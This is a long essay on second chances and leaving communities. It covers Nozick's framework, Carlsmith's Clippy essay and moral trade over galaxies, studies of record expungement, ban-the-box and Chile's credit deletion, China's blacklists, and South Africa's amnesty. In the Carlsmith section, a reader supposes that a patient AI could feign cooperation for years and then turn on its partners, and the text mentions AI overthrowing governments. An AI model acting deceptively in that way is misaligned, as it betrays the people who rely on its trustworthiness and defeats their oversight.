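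This filter is unreliable because people may stay in a place for reasons other than liking it. Suppose a woman rates life in her village at 60 and life in a town across the mountains at 75, but she would lose 20 points by moving because she would give up her house and rarely see her sisters. She stays, and the village looks as stable as if it were her ideal. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, concludes that stability is evidence of a good community only if people lose nothing by leaving and nobody forces them to stay. No real community meets the first condition. The filter even favours communities that make leaving expensive, since they lose fewer members than equally good communities that let people take their savings with them.

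### Leaving as a second chance

If a baker goes bankrupt and loses his neighbours' savings, he can open a smaller shop somewhere else, where people will judge him by his bread. In the nineteenth century many Americans who couldn't pay their debts left for Texas, some after chalking "G.T.T.", for "gone to Texas", on their doors. They didn't need anybody's forgiveness to start again, but their creditors were no better off, so leaving gave them a second chance without moral repair.

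Leaving can also make things worse for those who remain. The economist Albert Hirschman began *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to complain had switched. A community that loses all its dissenters this way may find it harder to notice its mistakes.

Some people can't afford to leave their community. In the 1960s a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, whose members owned everything in common, expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the property they had helped build up, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they had no claim to it. A member who only had doubts could see that acting on them would mean losing any share of the colony's property.

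Children are a harder case, because they didn't choose their community and may know of no other. Nozick wrote that they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he didn't settle how. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that only one of the three children in the case had testified about her own wishes. Fewer years of school make it harder to earn a living elsewhere, so letting the parents run their community this way made their children less free to leave it.

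A fresh start also depends on what the new neighbours know. Texas worked partly because news travelled slowly, and the visible records that Bostrom imagines would follow people anywhere. Nozick's communities can also refuse anyone they don't want. In his imaginary worlds, communities compete for members by offering each person as much as that person contributes. But if every community expects a man with a record of fraud to cause more harm than good, he gets no offers, so people like him, who most need a second chance, are the least likely to get one. In Nozick's thought experiment he could imagine companions who would value him, but in reality he has to find them. In 2009 a pastor in Florida opened a settlement for registered sex offenders, whom the law barred from living in many other places. It gave them homes, but mostly among people whom other communities had also turned away.

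### The value that a right to leave enforces

Some communities would not agree that their members should be free to leave. If they believe that anyone who leaves will go to hell, they may see a guaranteed right to leave as disastrous. Bader quotes the critic Fowler, who says such communities would think the minimal state "is forcing its ideals on them".

Bader replies that any set of common rules imposes something on the people who would prefer other rules. Having no common rules would disappoint nearly everyone too. He defends the framework on the grounds that people's preferences about their own community could, at least in principle, all be satisfied together, while their preferences about how others live could not. Nozick's "imperialists" would force their way of life on others. Under the framework they may live by their own ideals and even wish for conquest, but they may not attempt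 it.

This is a good answer to somebody who wants to rule strangers, but it is less convincing when a mother wants to keep her daughter in the faith. The mother thinks this preference is about her own community, though her daughter may think it is about somebody else's life. Under the framework, the daughter decides once she is an adult, because membership is a choice for each individual and not for her family or church. Nozick later came close to admitting that this is a value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in 2001 that a society may compel people only to follow an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against certain kinds of interference. This requires much less of people than most governments do, but it isn't neutral.

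### Living beside people who want paperclips

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar kind of respect in his essay "Being nicer than Clippy" (2024). Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would take people apart for materials. Writers on AI risk use it to show how dangerous a powerful agent with the wrong values could be. Carlsmith worries about where this thinking leads, because if even a small difference in values, backed by enough power, would produce a worthless future, then everyone has a reason to distrust nearly everyone else, including other humans.

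He separates two fears that people often confuse. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will end up with most of the universe and use it for something worthless. Ordinary morality gives a lot of guidance about killing and stealing, but much less about what people do with resources they obtained fairly.

To show the difference, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors and Mormons. He then supposes that the sect grows so rich by honest work that it will control most of the future, while everyone else keeps ample space to live as they like. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to losing a race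 to settle empty land, which would not justify the violence that people may use against an invader.

On this view, human ethics is more than a list of things to produce. A decent person who woke up among peaceful alien paperclip makers would not kill them, even if she could get away with it, because she would give their wishes some weight in themselves. Carlsmith adds that if AI systems like these aliens already share the world with us, and their interests matter morally, they should probably have some say in its future.

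Carlsmith's tolerance has limits. Privacy doesn't protect slaveholders or parents who abuse their children, and if home computers can one day run minds that suffer, it won't protect people who torture those minds. He admits that drawing these lines takes particular human values, so tolerance can't be neutral. He also admits that a world where everyone's boundaries are respected could still be bleak if nobody with any power cared about love or joy.

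One reader objected that AI might make sincere cooperation rarer. Most people cooperate because of their social instincts, and those who only pretend to are usually too impatient to keep it up. A patient AI could behave well for years and turn on its partners once it no longer needed them. It could also gain allies by copying itself instead of winning others over. This makes it more important to check whether a partner is trustworthy, but it gives no reason to treat different values as proof of bad faith.

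Another reader raises a more serious objection. Parents decide what a child eats, send her to school and have her vaccinated without her consent. Boundaries alone can't explain why this is acceptable and abuse isn't. People draw that line by asking what harms the child, and communities with different values disagree about what counts as harm.

Wei Dai argued that humanity should keep its options open. After millions of years of study, it might discover which values are right, and regret having given most of the universe to AI systems that don't hold them. If it waited, it could still share the universe later. Carlsmith answered that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Wei Dai saw differences between the two cases, but also said he might not give every human an equal say.

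### A trade between Earth and the galaxies

Carlsmith treats distant galaxies mainly as something to compete for. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people could bargain over them instead. They doubt that everyone will come to share the same values. They expect people's values to move further apart over long reflection, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. They have more hope for a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who find the right values, care about them and trade with everyone else.

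Philosophers call this moral trade, after a 2015 paper by Toby Ord. A man who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a woman who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. The gains can be far larger when people value different places. Suppose one group cares only about Earth and the rest of the Milky Way, while another has a linear view and values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. The table gives the share of its best possible outcome that each group achieves.

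| Starting point | Trade? | Earth group | Galaxy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns half of every galaxy | No | 50% | 50% |
| Each owns half of every galaxy | Yes | 100% | 99.999999995% |
| Galaxy group owns a millionth of every galaxy | No | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Galaxy group owns a millionth of every galaxy | Yes | 100% | 99.999999995% |

In both trades, the Earth group exchanges its share of the other galaxies for the whole Milky Way. The galaxy group gives up only one galaxy in 20 billion. Even when it starts with almost nothing, it can get nearly everything it wants, because the Earth group has no use for distant galaxies and would accept almost any offer for them.

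MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that make trade possible, such as how soon people want things and how much risk they accept. Sometimes the same resources can also serve two groups. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value only wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. The parties would have to trust each other to keep the bargain, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested that two AI systems could jointly build a third to carry out their deal, then take turns handing over their resources to it in small instalments.

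### Where bargains fail

Suppose ten equally rich groups all want the distant galaxies for different purposes, and each thinks the others' purposes are nearly worthless. If all ten have linear views and each gets a tenth of the galaxies, each will judge the future to be about 10% as good as it could be. A compromise would help only if one way of using a galaxy scored above 10% on all ten groups' measures, which is unlikely if each group values something very specific. Bargaining can be hardest for groups that resemble each other. Two sects that both want to fill the galaxies with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

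This kind of competition may also increase as people get richer. Somebody who mainly wants a comfortable life would sell a claim to a galaxy cheaply today. Once she has every comfort, she may want galaxies as collector's items or for shrines to herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that great wealth will make people more generous, but they estimate that billionaires now give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

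Bargains also get harder when one group thinks what the other does is evil. Suppose the galaxy group wants to build blissful machines, and the Earth group thinks each galaxy of them cancels a billionth of the Milky Way's value. Twenty billion such galaxies would cancel that value 20 times over, so the Earth group would refuse the trade in the table. If the groups start with equal shares, the Earth group could offer its galaxies on condition that the galaxy group builds something inoffensive in every galaxy, including those it already had. If the galaxy group considers the inoffensive version 90% as good, both sides gain, because the galaxy group gets 90% of what it wants instead of 50%. If it considers that version less than half as good, it does better by keeping its own half and building what it likes.

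One side can also pay the other to stop doing harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a minority who care about digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds well. Britain did something similar when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833 and paid the slave owners £20 million. The payment helped end a terrible wrong, but it rewarded the people responsible. The people they had enslaved had no part in the bargain and received nothing. Such payments also give others a reason to start doing harm so that somebody will pay them to stop.

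A bargain can become a threat. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he doesn't. Either way, he would think the world better if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely, and that people avoid publishing on the subject because it could give someone the idea of making one. They think people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose much of what they own to those who do. On views that count bads separately from goods or give them extra weight, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of a good future.

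Tobias Baumann proposed a partial defence against blackmail in 2018. An AI could adopt an additional goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing people from building platinum spheres of one particular size. A blackmailer would then threaten to build the spheres, and nobody would suffer if he did. But he has to believe that the AI has this goal, or he will go back to threatening what really matters. Laws against extortion might work better, though MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept them or that they would last.

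### If one side could win

In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants in parts of Europe tolerated each other. John Rawls called this a mere *modus vivendi*, because each side would have imposed its own faith if it had become strong enough. A bargain between values can be just as temporary, since its terms depend on how powerful each side is and what will happen if they don't agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse ultimately care about how good the world is according to the correct moral view. They care how much the other views gain mainly because nobody knows which view is correct. This reason applies only while that uncertainty remains, and the same is true of MacAskill's case for viatopia.

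Nozick's framework forbids conquest however strong the conqueror is, so it doesn't depend on a balance of power. It protects people's choice of how to live, and it leads to variety only because their choices differ. Nozick didn't value variety for its own sake. As Bader points out, if everybody came to want the same kind of life, a single uniform community would be right for them.

Suppose that, after the trade in the table, the galaxy group becomes strong enough to break the contract and take the Milky Way too, without losing anything. By its own measure, the total would rise by one part in 20 billion. A group that cared only about the total would take the Milky Way, but one with even a little of the respect that Carlsmith describes would leave Earth alone, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

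## Old records that lose their force: convictions, debts and blacklists

Where records follow people to every new town, a fresh start depends on whether their new neighbours act on what they know. Fenwick and colleagues therefore ask how institutions could keep an accurate record of a wrong but stop using it against the person who did it after a time.

Their hard-hearted judge comes from a scene near the end of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). A wrongdoer confesses to a man who has been judging him. His confession implies that they are alike, and he hopes the judge will admit it. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls this refusal the hard heart. Hegel also thinks the judge is a hypocrite, because judging is itself a deed done from a limited point of view. Forgiveness comes when the judge gives up his claim to purity and makes a kind of confession of his own. After that, Hegel writes,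 the wounds of the spirit heal and "leave no scars behind".

Fenwick and colleagues use the term "technological hard heart" for a system that keeps assessing people by their history, with no way to revise the result. They worry about a loop in which an old conviction puts a man in a high-risk category, so officials watch him more closely, record more minor breaches and keep him in the category. Because of the same label, he may also lose the job or flat that would have helped him stay out of trouble.

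They propose a "right to remain unfinished", under which no record or profile could have the final word on who a person is or may become. Four narrower rights would put it into practice:

- Older records would normally carry less weight, and an institution that still relied on one would have to justify doing so.
- People could ask for a new assessment on the strength of their later conduct, even if the old assessment was accurate when somebody made it.
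- Conclusions such as "high risk" would lapse after a set period unless somebody reached them again on current evidence.
- For some decisions there would be a date after which nobody could use the record, although an archive could keep it.

One objection is that software is already easier to correct than people. An auditor can inspect what a model takes into account, but can't inspect a parole board's reasoning in the same way. Fenwick and colleagues agree, and use the point to support their proposal. A programmer can make a model's classifications expire unless somebody deliberately regenerates them, whereas nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers.

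Letting a label expire may change little by itself. If a man's old conviction stays in the data, the model can give him the same label again the next day. Even without the conviction, the model might partly infer it from a two-year gap in his job history. A deadline therefore has to cover the use of the record and of obvious substitutes for it, as well as the label.

A deadline on use is also the only one of these proposals that must sometimes make predictions worse. A good predictor would already discount stale convictions and update old labels, but a deadline can stop an employer or a bank from using a record that still predicts something. Laws passed in several countries show who is harmed by the worse predictions.

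### What clearing a conviction does

For many years Michigan let people with very few convictions ask a judge, after at least five years, to remove one from public view. Prescott and Starr (2019), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied those who succeeded. Within a year their wages were over 22% higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found steadier or better-paid work. Only about 4% had a new conviction within five years.

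That low rate is reassuring about the people Michigan chose, but it doesn't show that clearing a record prevents crime. Everyone in the group had already waited years without reoffending, and a judge could turn down anyone who seemed a bad risk. The group was also small, since only 6.5% of eligible people obtained a clearance, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Starr and Prescott publish groundbreaking empirical study of expungement*.

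The wage gain is harder to interpret, because people choose when to apply. Suppose a woman finishes treatment for addiction, decides to look for proper work, and asks a judge to clear her record as part of the same effort. Her earnings will probably rise after the hearing, but some of the rise would have happened anyway.

Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, avoided this problem by studying three rules that clear records without anyone applying. They matched court files from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax records.

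| Rule | What employers stop seeing | When | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal credit reporting law | Charges that didn't end in conviction, for jobs paying under $75,000 | Seven years after the charge | The same people before and after the date |
| Maryland's stricter law | Convictions as well, for low-paid jobs | Seven years after the case ends | People in the other places, where old convictions stay visible |
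| Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law | Charges that didn't end in conviction | In 2019–20, on average five to six years after the charge | People whose records stayed open because they owed court fines |

None of the three rules raised employment on average. The federal rule certainly changes what employers see, because one large background-check company's reports covered more than 11 million charges and included no charges over seven years old that lacked a conviction. The Pennsylvania result is less certain because the state sealed the records just as the pandemic began. The tax records behind all three results don't measure housing, volunteering or peace of mind. Three of the five researchers had funding from the Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for automatic clearing and probably hoped for a different result.

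The one exception was work through online platforms, mostly driving for ride-hailing apps, which rose from about 3 people in 1,000 to about 7 once a record was seven years old. These companies check everyone's criminal record but give little weight to work history, so a driver whose check comes back clean can start at once. The increase was about as large for people with convictions in states that allow old convictions to be reported, so the companies probably apply their own seven-year limit even where no law requires it.

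### Why the studies disagree

In 2014, California voters reduced some felonies to misdemeanours. Some people asked for the change to their own record, while a public defender's office made it for many others without consulting them, in an almost random order. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) found in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* that only those who had probably asked did better in the job market. The researchers also wrote to some of the others about the change, but this made no difference.

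The people who asked had earned less than the rest in the year before the change ($6,003 compared with $7,920), according to the Cato Institute's *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*. But they had already become more likely to have a job before their records changed, as one would expect if people ask for a clean record when they are already trying to rebuild their lives. Michigan's 22% may therefore include a good deal of progress that people would have made anyway, although a clean record could still have helped those who were ready to use it.

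Timing also matters. Agan and colleagues asked people who make hiring decisions whether they would hire a well-qualified candidate whose background check showed a charge. Half would not hire the candidate if it was a minor drug charge from the previous year, even if it had not led to a conviction. By the seventh year, only 15 to 25% would still refuse someone who had never been convicted, depending on the charge. The law therefore hides these records when most employers have already stopped caring about them.

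By then the charge may already have done lasting damage. Employment falls straight after a first charge, and six years later it is still about 6 percentage points lower among people whose minor charge led to no conviction. Agan and colleagues suggest that the charge leaves people with gaps in their CVs, less experience and a habit of taking temporary jobs, all of which put off employers even when they can't see the charge. They call this scarring. The person judged is still worse off after the judge has relented, unlike in Hegel's account, where the wounds heal without scars.

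According to *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a US Census Bureau working paper, most of the earnings gap between people with and without criminal records existed before the record did. Deleting a conviction can't give someone the schooling or health they lacked beforehand.

If scarring is the main reason for the weak results, clearing records earlier should work better. Trials with medical debt point in that direction. Agan and colleagues cite one in which paying off people's hospital bills more than a year later did not improve their finances or mental health. In another, patients whose debts were cancelled before they left hospital went on to use more health care, so doctors found more cases of diabetes and depression. Medical debt is a different problem from a criminal charge, but both seem easier to lift before people have rearranged their lives around them.

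Clearing records earlier, however, would hide more useful information. In the Texas data, people with a recent charge were much more likely than others to face another one in the next five years. Six years after their last charge or conviction, they were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population. An employer who cared only about accurate prediction would therefore disregard these records at about the time the law clears them. So the no-release claim fails for old records even on efficiency alone. It is stronger for the first year or two, when a second chance would probably do the most good and an employer has the most reason to refuse it.

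### When employers guess instead

Many American states and cities have tried to help earlier by limiting when employers may ask about convictions. "Ban the box" rules remove the question, and its tick box, from job application forms. Employers can usually still check later, after a first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional offer in New York City. Supporters hope that employers will find it harder to reject someone for an old offence once they have met him. They also expected the rules to help black men in particular, because black men are more likely to have records.

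Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 made-up applications to employers in those two places, before and after the rules took effect. Each pair of applications came from two men, one with a name typical of black Americans and one with a name typical of white Americans, and some applicants were randomly given a conviction. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the rules didn't affect them, and the researchers could use them as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same months.

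Companies that asked job applicants about convictions were 62% more likely to call back those without one. But when these companies had to remove the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar black applicants grew from 7% to 45%. Apparently, some black applicants without convictions lost callbacks because employers suspected they had a record, and some white applicants with convictions gained callbacks because employers assumed they didn't.

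Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of his group. These employers relied on a stereotype and ignored better information on the same application, so this wasn't an efficient response to missing information. Some of the applicants had a school-equivalency certificate instead of a high-school diploma. According to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, the certificate is a much stronger sign of a criminal record than race is, yet it had no effect on callbacks.

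An employer who calls back fewer black applicants might still hire as many, so Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, looked at employment across the country as different places adopted the rules. Young black men without a college degree became 5.1% less likely to have a job, according to Econofact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men*.

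That finding now looks doubtful. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected mistakes in the list of which laws applied where. The estimate hardly changed in the survey that had produced the main result, but the effect disappeared in a second, much larger government survey, where a real effect should have been easier to detect. Differences between the samples didn't seem to explain the conflicting results.

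Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the study period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found no significant effect on employment among less-educated men of any race. Between 2004 and 2014, they did find a fall in employment among young black men like the one Doleac and Hansen had reported. But it came mostly from laws covering only state government jobs, which are too few to explain such a large drop, so they suspect it was a coincidence.

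The benefits are also disputed. Economist Terry-Ann Craigie found that the rules considerably improved the odds of employment for people with convictions, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. Her study mostly concerned public jobs, and other researchers found no gain in Seattle, where the law also covered private firms. Employers may not be following the rules closely. In 2016, about a fifth of businesses in the Minneapolis area still had the question on their forms.

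The experiment remains good evidence of how some employers in New Jersey and New York behaved when they could no longer ask about criminal records. It is weaker evidence of what happened to black men's employment nationally, where the harm may have been small or absent. Even so, hiding a fact doesn't stop people from guessing it, and people who have done nothing wrong can lose out because others guess that they have a record.

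### Chile deletes its defaults

Lenders also judge people by a group average when they lack information about them. Suppose 100 people look identical to a bank apart from their credit records. Sixty have always paid, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting on a new loan. Forty have missed payments before, and each has a 20% chance. If the bank can see these records and loses the whole loan when someone defaults, it breaks even by charging the first group about 5.3% interest and the second 25%.

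Now a law deletes the records. The bank sees 100 people with an average risk of 11%, and has to charge them all about 12.4% to break even. The people with past defaults pay half what they did, but the reliable ones pay more than twice as much. If 30 of the reliable borrowers don't borrow at that price, some loans that would have been good for both sides never happen. The average risk among the remaining 70 rises to 13.6%, and the break-even rate to 15.7%.

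In February 2012, Chile's Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of everyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000, in overdue debts at the end of 2011. The order covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. It applied only once, so bureaus went on recording new defaults. Banks could still see defaults on loans from other banks, but not unpaid debts to department stores or utility companies.

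In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2021), Liberman, Neilson and colleagues used data on every bank borrower in the country to study how the law changed the risk each person appeared to pose to a bank. They trained a model to predict who would default, first with the deleted records and then without them. People with deleted defaults looked safer, but 61% of borrowers looked riskier because banks could no longer tell them apart from people who had missed payments.

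Compared with borrowers whose predicted risk had stayed the same, those who now looked safer borrowed almost 12% more, and those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Because the riskier-looking group was larger, total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million in six months. Interest rates on small consumer loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans did not change.

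The people who lost most were poorer than average and took out small loans. They closely resembled the people Congress meant to help, except that they had paid their bills. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Seth Zimmerman, one of the Chile researchers, warns that such policies often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

A smaller American change in 2017 produced a similar pattern. Credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from people's files. People whose records were removed got credit card limits 6% higher, and their card debt rose by as much. Among people who had never had such a record, credit moved away from groups where the records were common, according to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*.

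Chile's law may still have done more good than harm. Liberman and colleagues estimate that the deletion increased the losses from lenders' poor information by 66%, but they count only gains and losses in the credit market. A default can also keep someone from getting a job if employers check credit reports. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) found that a bad credit record in Sweden reduced people's later chances of employment. A planner who measured only lending would call the deletion a mistake even if gains in employment outweighed the losses in the credit market.

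Within three years of the deletion, the number of people with a reported default had almost returned to its old level, partly because many of those with deleted records had defaulted again. Congress had ordered a similar deletion in 2002, so some borrowers may also have expected another. A law that deleted only the records of people who had since repaid would give borrowers a reason to repay, but it wouldn't help those who couldn't.

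### China's lists and the way off them

In China, people mostly have to earn their removal from official lists. The country's social credit system does not give each citizen a single national score, though foreign reports have often said it does. After the government published a plan for the system in 2014, the system developed as many separate lists and databases, a large share of which concern companies. The Supreme People's Court lists people who fail to comply with court judgments, tax officials list serious evaders, and market regulators list firms that break the law. The central bank keeps its own registry of loans. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, have given residents points, and the company behind Alipay offers a commercial score.

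The court's list has the harshest effects on individuals. People on it may not fly, take the fastest trains or send their children to expensive private schools. Under the court's rules, revised in 2017, someone who hides assets or breaks a spending ban normally stays on the list for two years. The court can add one to three years for violence or several breaches. There is no such time limit for someone who can pay but refuses. Once a debtor has paid, the court must remove them within three working days.

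The same rules contain two other ways off the list. The creditor can ask the court in writing to remove the debtor, and the court may agree. This gives the wronged party a say, unlike any of the American rules or Chile's deletion. A debtor who is too poor to pay can also come off after the court has suspended enforcement, if repeated searches find nothing he could pay with.

They also require officials to judge whether somebody has made amends. According to Human Rights Watch, a court blacklisted the lawyer Li Xiaolin in 2015 because it considered his court-ordered apology insincere. He found out the following year, when he couldn't buy a plane ticket home. An apology made under threat of a travel ban is poor evidence of remorse, and a court that can reject it for its tone has a lot of power over a person who has done what it asked.

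Other lists have their own procedures. In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make what it calls credit repair more uniform. The plan divides breaches into minor, general and serious ones. Minor breaches need not be made public. General ones stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. The state planning ministry issued the detailed measures on a trial basis in 2023 and revised them for 2026.

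A person or a company can apply for repair once the minimum period is over, if they have corrected the breach, paid any fine, met any other resulting obligations and publicly promised to obey the rules. The trial measures let everyone apply except where a law or a central policy document rules out repair. Anyone who submitted false documents got a new record, which stayed on display for three years and could not be removed early. Repair ends the public display, but the authorities can keep the information, much as Fenwick and colleagues recommend for archives.

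The central bank went further for small debts. A late payment normally stays in its registry for five years after the borrower settles it. In December 2025 the bank announced a one-off exception for individuals who had missed payments of up to 10,000 yuan each, about $1,400, between the start of 2020 and the end of 2025. If they repaid in full by 31 March 2026, the registry would automatically stop showing the missed payments.

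The scheme resembles Chile's, except that the borrower has to pay first. Lenders therefore lose less information. They can no longer tell late payers from punctual ones, but they can still see who never paid. Punctual borrowers may still pay slightly more, though the increase is probably smaller than in Chile. The condition shifts part of the cost to the people receiving the second chance, and anyone who couldn't find the money in time didn't get one. Pennsylvania's first round of automatic sealing similarly left out people who owed court fines. The state has since dropped that condition, but it still requires people to pay any compensation they owe to victims.

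### Who pays for a second chance

A creditor who forgives a debt gives up something of her own, but Chile's Congress made loans more expensive for other people. Those people had missed no payments, nobody asked them, and most of them probably never learned why their loans had become more expensive. Similarly, black applicants in New Jersey and New York who had no convictions lost callbacks. In both cases, the people harmed resembled those with a record, and they were often poor or already faced discrimination.

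That is a serious objection to hiding useful information, but it weakens as a record ages. If people with a six-year-old conviction are no more dangerous than anyone else, a company that can't see the conviction loses nothing useful, and there is no extra risk to pass on to others. A legislature can therefore make old records expire with little harm, though it should expect only modest benefits for most of the people affected. Those benefits may still be worth having, because up to a third of the people in the hiring survey would turn down a good candidate over a conviction even in the seventh year, when it gave them very little information.

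Recent records are more difficult, because they do predict something and somebody has to bear the risk. Taxpayers can share that risk, so that it doesn't fall on people who happen to look like offenders. Since 1966 the US government has offered employers free insurance against theft by workers they might otherwise consider too risky to hire, at very little cost to each taxpayer. An insured employer can know about a conviction and hire the applicant anyway, so he has no reason to guess who has a record.

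The economists Zoë Cullen, Will Dobbie and Mitchell Hoffman tested this idea in 2023 with nearly a thousand businesses that hired short-term workers through a staffing platform. At first, 39% were willing to accept people with a criminal record. More than half were willing if the platform insured the business against theft and damage. A single good review from an earlier job had a similar effect, as did a background check that covered only the past year.

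## South Africa's exchange of amnesty for truth

In the 1990s South Africa offered a second chance to people who had committed serious crimes, and their victims bore most of the burden. Under apartheid, a white minority government had separated people by race and denied the black majority the vote. Its police tortured and killed opponents, and some opponents of the government planted bombs and executed suspected informers. When the government and the African National Congress (ANC) negotiated an end to white rule, they agreed on an amnesty for political crimes. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, began its hearings in 1996, and one of its committees decided who would receive amnesty.

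### What an applicant had to do

Under the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995), individuals from any side could apply for amnesty, but organisations could not. The crime had to have been committed between March 1960 and a cut-off date that Parliament later moved to May 1994. Applicants submitted a sworn written account, and the committee turned away anyone who missed the deadline.

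Applicants then had to meet two main conditions. First, they had to disclose every relevant fact, and the committee refused anyone who lied about something important. Second, the crime had to have a political objective. To judge this, the committee considered the applicant's motive, whether he was following orders, whom he attacked, and whether the crime was in proportion to its purpose. Nobody could get amnesty for a crime committed for personal gain or out of malice towards the victim.

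Applicants did not have to show remorse or obtain the victim's consent. If they met the conditions, the committee had to grant amnesty. It could not help prisoners who said they had been wrongly convicted, because they had no offence to disclose.

Nobody could prosecute or sue a person for a crime once he had amnesty for it, or sue the state or organisation he had acted for. If he was in prison for the crime, he went free, and the law treated his conviction as if it had never happened. But the committee published his name and what he had done.

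The committee had to hold a hearing before it could grant amnesty for killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment. Victims could attend, testify and produce evidence, for example to show that the applicant was lying or had acted from a private grudge, but they could not veto the decision. If the committee granted amnesty over their objections, they could still apply for reparation, but the president and Parliament would decide what they received.

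The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* records 7,115 amnesty applications, of which the committee decided 5,489 without a public hearing. According to USIP's *Truth Commission*, the committee granted amnesty in 849 cases and refused it in 5,392. That tally probably omits some of the last decisions, because the committee worked until May 2001 and later counts put the grants above 1,100. Many of those refused were prisoners whose crimes were not political. Security policemen were much more successful. According to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*, thirty members of one unit applied for amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders, and the committee granted it in 120 instances and refused it in nine.

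### Why the Constitutional Court allowed it

Some victims' families went to court to stop the process. They included Nontsikelelo Biko, whose husband Steve died after police beat him in custody in 1977, and Churchill Mxenge, whose brother Griffiths, a lawyer, was murdered by a police death squad in 1981. They argued that amnesty took away the constitutional right to have a court settle legal disputes.

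In *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996), the Constitutional Court agreed that amnesty destroyed very basic rights, but ruled that the negotiators' interim constitution authorised this by ordering Parliament to provide an amnesty. Judge Ismail Mahomed, who wrote the main judgment, explained why the negotiators could reasonably have wanted one.

His first reason was that there was little evidence, because apartheid's crimes had mostly happened in secret and many witnesses were dead or unwilling to talk. Without amnesty, families would often keep a right to prosecute that nobody could use, and the people who knew what had happened would have good reason to stay silent. His second reason was that the old government's supporters might never have agreed to democracy if they expected revenge. The need for evidence also explained why victims had to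 give up their claims for damages, since a policeman would be unlikely to confess if he might lose his house as a result.

Mahomed admitted that this argument hardly applied to claims against the state, because a policeman who already had amnesty had little to lose if the government had to compensate the victim's family. For those claims, he relied mainly on cost. Apartheid had left millions of people without decent schools, housing or clinics, and most of them had no legal claim to anything. He held that Parliament was entitled to spend the country's limited money on them, and to help the victims of murder and torture through a separate reparations scheme.

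Judge John Didcott reached the same result reluctantly. He thought it was wrong to take legal claims away from the few people who had them just because many others had none, and he noted that nobody had told the court what those claims would cost. He was persuaded partly because victims would get something in return, although he described the exchange as "the indeterminate prospect of reparations for the concrete reality of legal claims".

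### Two readings of the bargain

A utilitarian can readily endorse this exchange. Political violence killed about 14,000 people during the four years of negotiations. If amnesty reduced the chance of a civil war by just five percentage points, and that war would have killed 100,000 people, amnesty saved 5,000 lives in expectation. Some murderers went unpunished, but prosecutors could probably have convicted only a few of them. Many families also learned how their relatives had died, and some recovered their bodies. A court acquitted Wouter Basson, who had run apartheid's chemical and biological weapons programme. Tutu then wrote, in his foreword to the last part of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report (2003), that amnesty applicants had often confessed to worse crimes than those in the Basson trial and had caused much less anger.

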